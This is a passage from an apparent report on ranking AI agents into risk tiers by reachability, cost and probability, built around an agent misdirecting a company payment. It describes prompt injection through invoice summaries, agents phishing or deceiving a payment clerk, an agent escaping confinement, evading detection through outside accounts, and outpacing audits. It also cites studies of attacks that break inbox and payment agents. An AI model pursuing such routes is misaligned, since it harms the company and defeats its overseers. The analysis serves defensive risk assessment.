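Exact prices are much harder to find when a step has several requirements. Suppose a payment needs approval from both a clerk and a manager. An introduction to either one costs $3, while a $4 trade association membership gives access to both. An assessor who prices each person separately will choose the two introductions and arrive at $6, although the agent could spend only $4.

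The true price is at least that of the most expensive requirement, here $3, and at most the sum of all of them, here $6. Both bounds are easy to compute. The agent can afford the target if the sum fits the budget, and can't if the most expensive requirement alone exceeds it. A conservative analysis would count the cases in between as reachable.

Finding the exact minimum cost of reaching a target is NP-hard in general. Suppose a target has many requirements, and each available purchase costs $1 and meets some of them. The minimum cost in dollars is then the smallest number of purchases that together meet every requirement. Finding that number is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

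Some security models avoid part of this difficulty by looking for a single path. *FASHION* (2019), a model for configuring computer networks, distinguishes points that need all their inputs from points that need only one when it computes what an attacker can reach. But it represents the most effective attack as one path from start to target. An assessor who added up the weights along a single path would leave out any steps the agent had to take off that path, and would make some targets look easier to reach than they are.

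### Harsanyi on the cost of power

Social scientists had a similar argument about power between people. In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl described power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, replied that a measure of power must also include what A gives up to acquire or use it, which he calls the costs of A's power, and what B loses by refusing, which he calls the strength of A's power.

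*Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) uses the example of buying bread to show why A's costs matter. A, the customer, can get a loaf from a baker by drawing a gun, begging, offering a million dollars or paying the marked price. Each method might work, so a measure based only on the effect would treat them alike. Baldwin also argues that we can't say whether someone is "willing" to do something until we know the price. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse to do it for a million.

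A closure has the same fault. It counts the clerk as someone who might misdirect a payment, however much the agent would have to offer, which in effect assumes an unlimited budget. Baldwin argues in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971) that scholars of international politics made a related mistake. They judged attempts at influence by whether the other side gave way and mostly left out what the influencing side lost in the process. His counterexample is the Vietnam War. Few people would have called American pressure appropriate if it had succeeded but caused anarchy in the United States.

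The prices on a graph count only the costs to A, but the costs to B of refusing also matter. The clerk can ignore a stranger's email without effort but has to check an invoice by hand to reject the invoice reader's summary. So although both agents' routes are free, the invoice reader has the stronger power over the clerk in Harsanyi's terms. The invoice reader wouldn't need to ask for anything to use this power. Harsanyi gives the example of a country that induces another to attack a third by supplying it with arms, without conditions. An invoice reader that filled in the payment form in advance would similarly make the wrong payment the easiest option.

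Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, wanted to extend Harsanyi's concept to cover influence through manipulating information, and warned of pitfalls in Harsanyi's treatment of costs. According to Baldwin, Nagel held that whatever A has to do to get its way is evidence of B's power over A. On that view, a platform that makes accounts expensive has some power over the agents that want them. Nagel later qualified this, because such effects need not reflect what the weaker party wants. A high price for accounts might come from a deliberate defence or just from expensive phone contracts.

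### What accounts and errands cost

Account prices are unusually well documented. The $0.26 in the payment example comes from a University of Cambridge index of what vendors charge for the text-message verification that a new account requires. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers identified 17 vendors, picked the ten with the most traffic, and use four of them at a time. Their analysis, published in *Science* in December 2025, covers the year to July 2025.

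| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also differ by platform, averaging $1.02 globally for WhatsApp and $0.08 for Meta.

For a Facebook account, the relevant price is the lowest in any country, not the price in the company's own country, because someone can use an account registered in one country to post about another without most readers noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the phone number shows where an account comes from, so someone who needs a local account has to pay the local price.

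A working account also costs more than the listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another. An agent that paid $0.26 for every attempt would spend about $1.24 per working account with the first provider and less than $0.29 with the second.

The evidence on human help is much thinner. The RentAHuman jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar collected all date from 14 days in February 2026, just after the site opened. They classified posters by the identifier the site assigns at login. Programmatic channels accounted for 99 jobs, or 32.7% of the total, with 52 posted through keys issued to programs and 47 through a connection for AI assistants. They call this share a lower bound because a program can also operate a browser. After launch week the share fell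 to 24.3%.

The median price was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar excluded two joke listings of about a million dollars each, and the rest ranged from $1 to $1,000. The median combines fixed fees with hourly rates, which made up 13.5% of the listings, so some jobs would have cost more than the listed figure. Two researchers also separately sorted the suspicious jobs into six categories of abuse, and they agreed closely. The median was below $25 in four of the six categories, so many harmful errands would cost less than the typical job on the site.

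The $25 is an asking price, and few jobs seem to have led to a hire. The study reports in its text that 295 of the 303 jobs, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, because its tables list 168 jobs as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 must be the number of worker places filled, since one job can hire many people and nine jobs account for 194 of the 295. The jobs offered 12,049 places, so about 2.4% were filled. A separate breakdown by channel gives 0.8%, which matches neither figure. That breakdown also lists 29,953 applications, while the study reports 50,953 elsewhere.

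Some posters may have paid nothing. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because nearly all the "completed" jobs showed no worker hired. One application can't establish that, and posters could have closed their jobs for other reasons. The possibility still matters, because a conservative analysis should use the lowest price an agent might pay. An estimate that is too high could leave a reachable target out of the set. The median is a reasonable estimate of what an honest employer would offer, but a dishonest one might get the work for less.

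### The five agents priced

The prices barely separate the agents in the payment example.

| Agent | Cheapest route to the misdirected payment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Makes the payment itself | $0 |
| Invoice reader | Misleads the clerk in a summary | $0 |
| Support agent | Emails the clerk | $0 |
| Web researcher | Opens an account, then emails the clerk | $0.26 |
| File sorter | None | Out of reach at any price |

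Sorting by price gives three classes and 1.37 bits on average, less than the declared tiers (1.52) or the step count (1.92). Even that overstates how useful the classes are, since nobody would give two agents different safeguards because of 26 cents. With any budget of $0.26 or more, the classes are the same as the closure's and carry 0.72 bits. Using the Japanese price wouldn't help much, because a $5 budget would still cover it.

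Monetary cost separates the agents poorly because most of what protects the payment, such as the company's filter and the clerk's judgement, costs the agent nothing to test, however rarely it gets past them. Requiring a second signature from someone who also reads email would not change any price in the table. The agent could also try to bribe the clerk, but a bribe would cost more than asking, so it would never be the cheapest route.

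Prices are more informative when the target has to be bought. Suppose the target is a photograph of a competitor's warehouse, and none of the agents knows anyone nearby. An agent with $25 could probably get the picture, but one without money would have to persuade someone to take it for free. The general assistant, which can pay, would be in a different class from the web researcher, which has no payment tool.

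The web researcher's lack of money also affects whether it can reach the original target, the payment. The company hasn't given it 26 cents, so it would have to find the money or a free provider. An assessor could reasonably set its budget at zero and count the payment as out of reach, but would have to recheck this whenever the company connected the agent to a shared account or a paid service.

### Spending caps

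A budget affects how much an agent can do more than whether it can do something at all. For example, $200 pays for eight errands at the median price or 769 account verifications at the US price. The set *W*(*a*, *B*) doesn't show these totals because, like a closure, it treats each target separately.

The general assistant's $200 limit applies to each payment, so it does little to limit total spending. Fifty $200 payments come to $10,000, enough for 400 errands. To limit reach, a cap has to apply to a running total, and the period matters because $200 a day is $73,000 a year. The cap should also cover every agent that draws on the same funds. Ten agents with $200 each could put $2,000 into one target if they were working together or had all received the same hidden instruction.

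Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how fast each agent can post jobs and requiring a person to approve jobs that exceed a set price or number of workers, or that carry certain types of risk. A limit on the price per worker alone would miss a job that pays 500 people $1 each, which could cost up to $500. A threshold at the median price of $25 would let about half of the site's listings through without review.

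A spending cap is as easy to enforce and audit as a declared permission. The owner also knows in advance roughly what a lower cap would prevent. If the cap on total spending were cut from $200 to $20, the agent could no longer pay for the median errand, although it could still hire people for cheaper ones.

In the payment example, a spending cap of $0 would stop the general assistant's direct payment. The example prices that step at $0 because the payment is the target, not an expense of reaching it, but a payment system would still count it against the cap. The cap would also stop the web researcher from paying for verification, but it would not stop the invoice reader or the support agent, which need no money.

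A cap also limits only what the agent itself spends. When the clerk sends $10,000 of the company's money to the wrong account, the agent's total stays at zero. To limit this loss, the company would have to cap the clerk's payments too.

### Time and the risk of detection

Steps also take agents time, though often not much. On RentAHuman, the median gap between job postings was four minutes for jobs posted programmatically and about 34 minutes for jobs posted through the website. The busiest account using the connection for AI assistants posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Waiting for a person to accept and do a job takes far longer.

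That waiting time gives the owner a chance to interrupt a slow route. If a reviewer audits a sample of an agent's work every two weeks, as at Dayos, a route that takes a month will probably overlap with at least two audits, while one that takes an hour can easily be over before the first. An assessor could therefore compare the fastest route to a target with the time the company needs to notice and respond.

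Detection is harder to include in the weights. The Cambridge researchers note that some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration, so a failure can make the next attempt more expensive. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that each step has a fixed weight, whatever happened before. An assessor can handle a ban by drawing separate points for "agent with a clean address" and "agent with a banned address", but this makes the graph larger.

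A cost limits what an agent can reach only if the agent can run out of what it is spending, such as money, accounts or time before someone intervenes. A clerk who diverts a payment risks losing a job and being prosecuted, while the web researcher risks an account that cost 26 cents, and any fine would fall on its owner. The threat of punishment may affect whether an agent tries something, but it doesn't limit the agent's reach, because cost-weighted reachability assumes that the agent does try.

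Adding these costs together requires an exchange rate. Baldwin argues in *Power and Social Exchange* that money sets economic exchange apart, because favours, approval and compliance have no generally accepted unit of value. An hour of delay or a one-in-ten risk of discovery has no market price either. If an assessor values an hour at $10, the resulting order of agents depends partly on that choice, and another assessor could choose differently.

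The alternative is to set separate limits on money and time, such as at most $200 and at most two days. This avoids the exchange rate but makes the search slower, because the algorithm can no longer keep only the cheapest route to each point. It has to keep a slow, cheap route as well as a fast, expensive one, since either might turn out to fit both limits. Ten stages that each offer this choice can produce 1,024 routes worth keeping, and the exact problem is NP-hard in general. Rounding to whole dollars and hours usually makes it manageable, since the algorithm then needs to keep only the fastest route to each point for each dollar amount up to the limit.

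### Prices that change

A classification based on prices can go out of date while the agents stay the same. The cost of running the model changes fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75% on a multiple-choice science exam, for example, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

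The rate at which costs fall varies a lot. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, and longer jobs may involve expenses that benchmarks don't measure.

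These declines apply to the agent's own work, not to what it buys. Suppose a route to some target needs $100 of model use, for research and a long correspondence, and one $25 errand. If only the model use gets cheaper, by a factor of 13 each year, the route's total price changes as follows.

| When | Model use | Errand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| In one year | $7.69 | $25 | $32.69 |
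| In two years | $0.59 | $25 | $25.59 |

An assessor with a $50 budget would exclude this target today. It would come within budget in about six and a half months, or about eleven at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. The route's cost never falls below that of the errand, so in the long run it depends on human labour and bought access.

Frequent reviews can keep this under control. An assessor who reviews prices once a year would have to divide today's model costs by 13 to be sure of catching everything that will become affordable before the next review. With quarterly reviews, dividing by two would be enough at the average rate, but not for the newest capabilities, whose cost at first falls by about two-thirds in a quarter.

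The price of bought access can rise or fall. In the 30 days before national elections, Telegram verifications cost 12% more on average and WhatsApp verifications 15% more, according to the Cambridge researchers, probably because of demand from influence campaigns. Vendors also suspended Russian verifications after Russia banned third-party account registration. If a company set the boundary between two tiers close to the price of an account, an election could change the tier of an agent that needed a local number.

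## Weighting steps by probability

An agent can try to get past the company's filter and the clerk's judgement at no cost, but together they stop most attempts. An assessor can account for this by giving each step a chance of success instead of a price. Probability-weighted reachability is how likely an agent is to reach a target if it tries.

Let *p*(*e*) be the chance that step *e* works once the earlier steps on the route have worked. The chance that a whole route *q* works is the product of its steps:

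*P*(*q*) = ∏ { *p*(*e*) : *e* is a step in *q* }

The web researcher has to open an account, get an email past the filter and persuade the clerk, so its chance of doing all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. A step that always works multiplies the total by 1, so adding a free forwarding mailbox doesn't change the probability.

### Finding the likeliest route

Dijkstra's algorithm adds the weights along a route, but a route's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each step gets the weight −log₂ *p*(*e*), the route with the smallest total weight is the most probable one. No probability is above 1, so no weight is negative, and the algorithm works as it does for prices.

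With logarithms to base 2, each halving of a step's probability adds 1 to its weight. Opening an account weighs 1, getting past the filter 0.32 and persuading the clerk 4.32. The total is 5.64, and 2^−5.64 gives back the route's probability of 0.02. Persuading the clerk accounts for about three-quarters of the route's weight but adds nothing to its price.

The method works only if each step has the same probability however the agent reached it. If the clerk is more likely to believe a summary than a stranger's email, the assessor has to draw "clerk reading a summary" and "clerk reading an email" as separate points. Steps with several requirements cause the same problem here as they did with prices.

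*ATAG* (2025), a method for drawing attack graphs of AI-agent applications, also multiplies scores along each path to a goal, then ranks the paths by the product. Each agent's score is an attack's impact times its success rate, so the product isn't a probability. If impact runs from 0 to 1, a low-impact agent in the middle of a path lowers the path's score, even if it always passes on malicious instructions.

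### Reaching the target by any route

An agent with several routes has a better chance than its best route alone would give it. Suppose the web researcher can apply to two email providers, each with a 0.5 chance of giving it an account. Each route then has a 0.02 chance of reaching the payment. Adding the two gives 0.04, which is too high because both routes go through the same filter and the same clerk. The chance that at least one provider gives it an account is 0.75, so the chance of reaching the payment is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.03.

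The sum is too high because it double-counts the cases where both accounts open. The true probability always lies between the probability of the most likely route and the sum over all routes, here between 0.02 and 0.04. A conservative analysis could use the sum if there are few enough routes to list.

Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, give the general definition. Each step is open or closed at random, independently of the others, and the chance of reaching *t* from *a* is the total probability of all the patterns that leave some open route:

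*P*(*a*, *t*) = Σ { *P*(*ω*) : *ω* is a pattern of open and closed steps with an open route from *a* to *t* }

Four uncertain steps can succeed or fail in 16 patterns, and 30 steps in about a billion. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the exact sum over these patterns is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions, and nobody expects a fast exact method. The problem is still #P-complete if every step has a probability of one half, or if the graph has no loops.

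An assessor can instead use simulation, opening and closing the steps at random many times and counting how often the target is reachable. If the chance is 0.02, about 5,000 runs give an estimate that is typically off by a tenth of the true value. If the chance is one in a billion, the assessor would need billions of runs to see one success.

Feng and colleagues proved in 2026 that a much faster estimate is always possible, settling a question that had been open for decades. Their algorithm estimates the chance of reaching each point, roughly from most to least likely, and restarts its searches from saved states so that it doesn't repeat the easy early steps each time it explores an unlikely later one. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of points times the number of steps, divided by the square of the permitted error.

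The error is relative, so an assessor can tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million. The guarantee doesn't extend to the chance of failing to reach the target. Feng and colleagues show that estimating this chance when it is tiny is at least as hard as a counting problem for which researchers expect no efficient approximation. This limit matters less for risk tiers, which mostly depend on small chances of success. The larger obstacles are the assumption that steps are independent and the need to find a probability for each one.

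### One attempt and a hundred

For a single attempt, the example gives a clear order.

| Agent | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoice reader | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.994 |
| Support agent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.994 |
| Web researcher | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.867 |
| File sorter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single-attempt column has four classes and carries 1.92 bits, the same as the step count. Unlike the step count, it also shows how far apart the classes are. The general assistant is 20 times as likely to succeed as the invoice reader, which is 2.5 times as likely to succeed as the web researcher.

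The other columns assume that attempts are independent. If one attempt succeeds with chance *p*, all *n* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The invoice reader's chance of having reached the payment at least once passes 0.5 on its 14th attempt, and the web researcher's on its 35th. After 100 attempts, the chance is above 0.86 for all four agents that can reach the payment, and few companies would give an agent at 0.867 lighter safeguards than one at 0.994. A single tier boundary at 0.5 produces the same classes as the closure, which carry 0.72 bits.

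This happens for any chance *p* above zero, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the agent can try forever, probability-weighted reachability reduces to a closure.

With a limited number of attempts, though, a small chance per attempt stays small overall. Suppose the file sorter has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping its confinement, and could then do whatever the web researcher can. Its chance of success is 0.00002 for one attempt and about 0.002 for 100. All five agents fell into one closure class because of this same doubt about confinement.

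### Attempts that depend on one another

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this makes a large difference. The web researcher's 0.867 is calculated as if every attempt started afresh, with a new account, a new verdict from the filter and a clerk who treats each request as the first. But some outcomes may stay the same across attempts. An email provider that rejects the agent today may reject it every time, and a filter that blocks one message will probably block similar ones.

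| Outcomes settled once | Chance of success in 100 emails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.867 |
| Opening the account | 0.49 |
| Opening the account and passing the filter | 0.40 |
| Those two and the clerk's decision | 0.02 |

The chance for a single attempt is the same in every row. A rate of 0.05 for the clerk could mean that every clerk has a 1-in-20 chance of giving in, or that one clerk in 20 always gives in and the others never do. A test that sends each clerk one message can't distinguish these cases.

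An agent may also improve with practice. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested AI agents that manage an inbox. Six agents recognised every phishing email from older public collections and carried out none of the requests. The researchers then let a program revise its instructions for writing phishing emails based on how each agent responded. On a failure score from 0 to 1 that combines missed phishing, compliance and classification errors, Alibaba's Qwen model went from 0.12 before the revisions to 0.95 after them. Kimi, Grok and GPT models also got much worse, while the Claude and Gemini models changed little. If an attacker learns like this, the success rate of its first attempt is a poor guide to that of its fiftieth.

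The people on the receiving end learn too. Suppose the clerk reports half of the false requests that fail, and the company shuts the agent down after the first report. Each attempt by the support agent succeeds with chance 0.05 and leads to a report with chance 0.475. Otherwise, the agent tries again. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 0.095

no matter how patient it is. Reporting keeps the support agent far below the 0.994 that 100 independent attempts would give.

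The web researcher may escape this limit. Its emails come from an outside account, so if someone reports them, the company has no reason to suspect its own agent. If it can continue with new accounts, and its attempts are otherwise independent, its cumulative probability passes the support agent's 0.095 on the fifth attempt. The web researcher looked the safest of the three after one attempt, but it could be the most dangerous in the long run.

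### How often people fall for messages

The 0.05 in the example is invented, but researchers have measured success rates for similar deceptions. The best recent field experiment is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026). They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. They found public information online about roughly half of the employees, and locally run language models used it to write personal messages to most of that half. A control group from that half, and all the other employees, received one of two generic emails. A senior researcher wrote 100 personal messages by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

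| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by the researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row because they divide by the 3,310 emails sent instead of those delivered. The second row has only 99 people, so the true rate for handwritten messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%.

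They conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compare differ somewhat. In the control group, whose members had public information online, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the AI-written generic email, compared with 3.2% of staff without such information. Compared with the control group, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly half. That comparison is also uncertain, because it rests on about 300 people who were sent the generic email.

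Other experiments found much higher rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Fully automated personal emails got 54% of their recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. These rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people. The control rate was also three times that at the university, which suggests that these participants clicked more readily on any email.

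The channel also matters, though the evidence is weaker. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, showed 12 people in Munich 25 messages each, covering five channels and five emotional appeals. Participants imagined having a placeholder name and said whether they would respond.

| Channel | Would respond |
|---|---|
| Phishing email with the recipient's name | 53.3% |
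| Generic phishing email | 48.3% |
| Pop-up window | 15% |
| Text message | 13.3% |
| Phone call | 6.6% |

Half of the 12 participants were under 23, and participants risked nothing by answering yes. One person's answer to a message changes its rate by more than eight percentage points. The order of the channels is more believable than the rates, because everyone saw the same appeals in each channel. In the scenario closest to the payment example, a supposed chief financial officer asked the recipient to open a report urgently. Three participants would have responded to the generic email, four to the email with their name, one to the phone call and none to the text message.

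Phone calls did badly partly because participants distrusted calls in general or thought the request should have come by email. People don't seem able to protect themselves by recognizing artificial voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam recordings to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% correctly as human or AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Neither experiment included a live conversation, in which a caller can answer doubts.

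### When the clerk is an AI agent

Companies increasingly let agents approve requests, so the clerk in the example might itself be an agent. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 11 models resist deception when they act for a user. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, take place in simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps. In each task the attacker, GPT-5.4, can only send messages. It impersonates someone, such as a relative, and builds up from small requests to large ones. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or gives away sensitive information.

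Every model failed some of the time. In Chinese, the attacks' success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. These figures already include some repeated attempts, because each task is a long conversation in which the attacker changes tactics after a refusal. Some tasks are also deliberately severe, and at the hardest level accomplices control the channels the agent might use to check a story.

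The rates depend heavily on how the owner sets up the agent. Adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4 cut successful attacks in Chinese from 18.1% (29 of 160 tasks) to 0.6% (one task). With the same instructions, the rate was 45% when the attacker also hid commands in its messages. An assessor who had measured only the ordinary attacks would have rated that agent almost immune. He et al. also found that no model without extra training or safety instructions checked even a third of the claims it could have.

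### From a click to a payment

None of these experiments measured the chance that a payment clerk sends money to the wrong account because an agent asked, which is the probability used in the example. A click takes a second and seems harmless, while a payment has to follow a procedure and leaves a record with the clerk's name on it. If 10% of clerks would click on a convincing email, a 0.05 chance of payment would require half of them to make the payment. For an email from a stranger, 0.05 is probably too high.

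In the university experiment, the researchers had their server placed on the spam filter's whitelist, so the click rate leaves out the filter step, which the example counts separately at 0.8. Staff knew a phishing exercise was coming and had received training material a week before, which probably lowered the rate. The attackers used small open models and only five web pages per person, so a stronger model might do better.

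Agents inside the company have advantages that no outside sender has. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate AI-written phishing emails that contained up to four levels of detail about their own jobs. The odds that a participant would intend to click rose 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Doubling the odds in the example would raise the probability from 0.05 to about 0.10. Participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers indicate what seems convincing rather than what they would do at work. Wrong or vague details made messages less believable, but an invoice reader would have accurate, specific ones.

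An agent may not need to deceive anyone to gain access. The support agent writes from the company's real address and could ask a colleague to add it to a mailing list or share a folder, which staff do for each other every day. The experiments cover requests that recipients should refuse, and the success rate for ordinary-looking requests could be far higher.

The number of people an agent can ask also matters more than any single rate. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. An AI-written personal email cost the university researchers about $0.03, so money would hardly limit how many people an agent could ask. The collapse after many attempts is realistic for targets that any employee could provide, such as a working login, but less realistic for the payment, which only one clerk can make.

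### Ranking software flaws by the chance of attack

Computer security already has a widely used ranking based on probability, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It gives each publicly recorded software flaw a score between 0 and 1. FIRST, the association of security response teams that hosts EPSS, defines the score in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as the probability of observing any attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model learns from past attempts which features are associated with attacks, such as whether someone has published code that exploits the flaw.

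Owners of computer systems have a problem much like the collapse of agents into one class, because they have too many recorded flaws to fix at once and most are never exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* for the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023, and it fell because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited. The 1.4% figure doesn't measure the share of flaws that attackers will eventually use, because evidence of an attack often appears months or years after publication.

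Ranking by probability finds the few flaws that attackers exploit much better than ranking by severity. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the third version of EPSS on attacks seen in December 2022. Attackers went on to exploit 78.5% of the flaws that scored 0.36 or more, and these made up 67.8% of all exploited flaws. At its best threshold, the standard severity score flagged 13.7% of all flaws, but attackers exploited only 6.5% of those, and the score missed two-thirds of the exploited flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws and scores 0.633 on a measure of ranking, up from 0.514 for the fourth. On that measure, a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.025.

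Even so, combining many scores brings back the problem of repeated attempts. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* works out the risk to an organisation with 100 flaws, each with a 5% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, the same sum as for 100 attempts by the invoice reader. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends a 30-day score to a year in a similar way:

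*P*₃₆₅ = 1 − (1 − *P*₃₀)^(365/30)

A 5% chance of exploitation in a month becomes about 46% over a year. Both calculations assume independence, although a flaw that nobody attacked in January is probably less likely to be attacked in February. EPSS is still useful because its users compare flaws over the same fixed period. An assessor could similarly compare agents over one attempt, or over the number of attempts expected before someone notices.

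EPSS predicts whether someone will attempt an attack, whereas in the example the agent always tries and only its success is uncertain. FIRST doesn't track whether attempts succeed. The score also doesn't account for the owner's defences or how much damage an attack would do, so FIRST warns against treating it as a complete measure of risk.

### Whether the agent tries

The chance that an agent causes some harm has two factors:

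*P*(harm) = *P*(tries) × *P*(succeeds, if it tries)

Ranking agents by how often their attempts succeed can give the opposite order from ranking them by their chance of making a wrong payment per task. Suppose the general assistant works only from its owner's instructions and attempts a wrong payment in one task out of 100,000. The invoice reader handles documents from strangers, and hidden text makes it attempt a wrong payment in one task out of 1,000. The general assistant's attempts always succeed, so its chance per task is 0.00001. Only 5% of the invoice reader's attempts succeed, but its chance per task is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, five times as high.

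There is good reason to include both factors if tiers are meant to reflect actual risk. Risk depends partly on the probability of harm, and an agent that never attempts a harmful step does no harm. Without the first factor, the general assistant scores 1 however well it behaves, and reviewers may spend most of their time on capable agents that have never misbehaved. EPSS outperformed the severity score, which doesn't account for what attackers are likely to do, and this shows how much effort such a ranking can waste.

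EPSS, however, draws on records of attempted attacks, and there is no obvious equivalent for agents. Sensors around the world record attackers trying to exploit the same flaws at many organisations. Agents differ in their models, instructions and tools, and an owner may never notice an agent's failed attempt. Calculating a rate from the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI would require knowing how many tasks there were in which agents could have exceeded their access but didn't.

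Past incidents could also mislead. FIRST leaves recent attacks out of the data EPSS uses to score a flaw, because otherwise the model would give low scores to flaws whose exploitation nobody had observed. Ranking agents by their incident records would similarly make the ones nobody monitors look safest.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. If an agent makes no attempt in *n* test tasks, its true attempt rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without an attempt, all resembling real use, and the owner would have to repeat them after changing the model. The chance of success if the agent tries is easier to measure, because testers can tell the agent to try, then count the successes. That chance can also change, as the effect of GPT-5.4's safety instructions shows, but a few hundred trials will reveal a change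 of that size.

If hidden text can take over an agent, the attacker decides what the agent tries to do, and its own good behaviour offers little protection. The advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to plan for an attacker with access to the model's tools therefore concerns how likely a step is to succeed if tried.

For now, an agent's chance of success if it tries is the better basis for its tier, mainly because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that it will try. This will put some well-behaved agents in too high a tier. An owner who wants a lower tier for one of them can reduce its chance of success, for example by removing its payment tool, and can check the result without proving what the agent would never attempt.

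## Turning the measures into risk tiers

The company in the payment example could now rank its five agents in five ways. The rankings differ, so the choice of method would determine which agents a reviewer looks at first.

| Agent | Declared permissions | Closure contains the payment | Fewest steps | Lowest price | Chance in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sorter | Low | No | No route | No route | 0 |
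| Invoice reader | Low | Yes | 2 | $0 | 0.05 |
| Web researcher | Medium | Yes | 3 | $0.26 | 0.02 |
| Support agent | Medium | Yes | 2 | $0 | 0.05 |
| General assistant | High | Yes | 1 | $0 | 1 |

The methods disagree most about the invoice reader. Its permissions put it with the file sorter, but it ties with the support agent on steps, price and chance of success. Its permissions list is accurate, since the company lets it only read invoices and write summaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information can flow. The authority graph has no arrow from the invoice reader to the clerk, because nobody gave the invoice reader any authority over payments. The information graph does have one, because the summaries flow to the clerk. The permissions list misses this connection because it covers only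 authority.

The web researcher is one tier above the invoice reader by permissions but ranks below it by steps and chance of success. The permissions rule scores contact with outsiders, which matters more for a leak of customer records than for a payment that an insider has to make. The web researcher's medium rating may therefore be reasonable overall, even though it is too high for the payment target relative to the invoice reader's rating.

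The general assistant ranks level with the invoice reader on price, because asking the clerk is free. It ranks alone at the top on permissions, steps and chance of success, although it can pay only $200 at a time. None of these measures includes the size of the loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius, meaning how far the harm spreads. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

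If the clerk's payments average $10,000, one attempt by the invoice reader has an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, compared with $200 for the general assistant. This moves the invoice reader above the general assistant to the top of the ranking, but only if the clerk's chance of being misled is above 0.02, and nobody has measured that chance.

### Six tests

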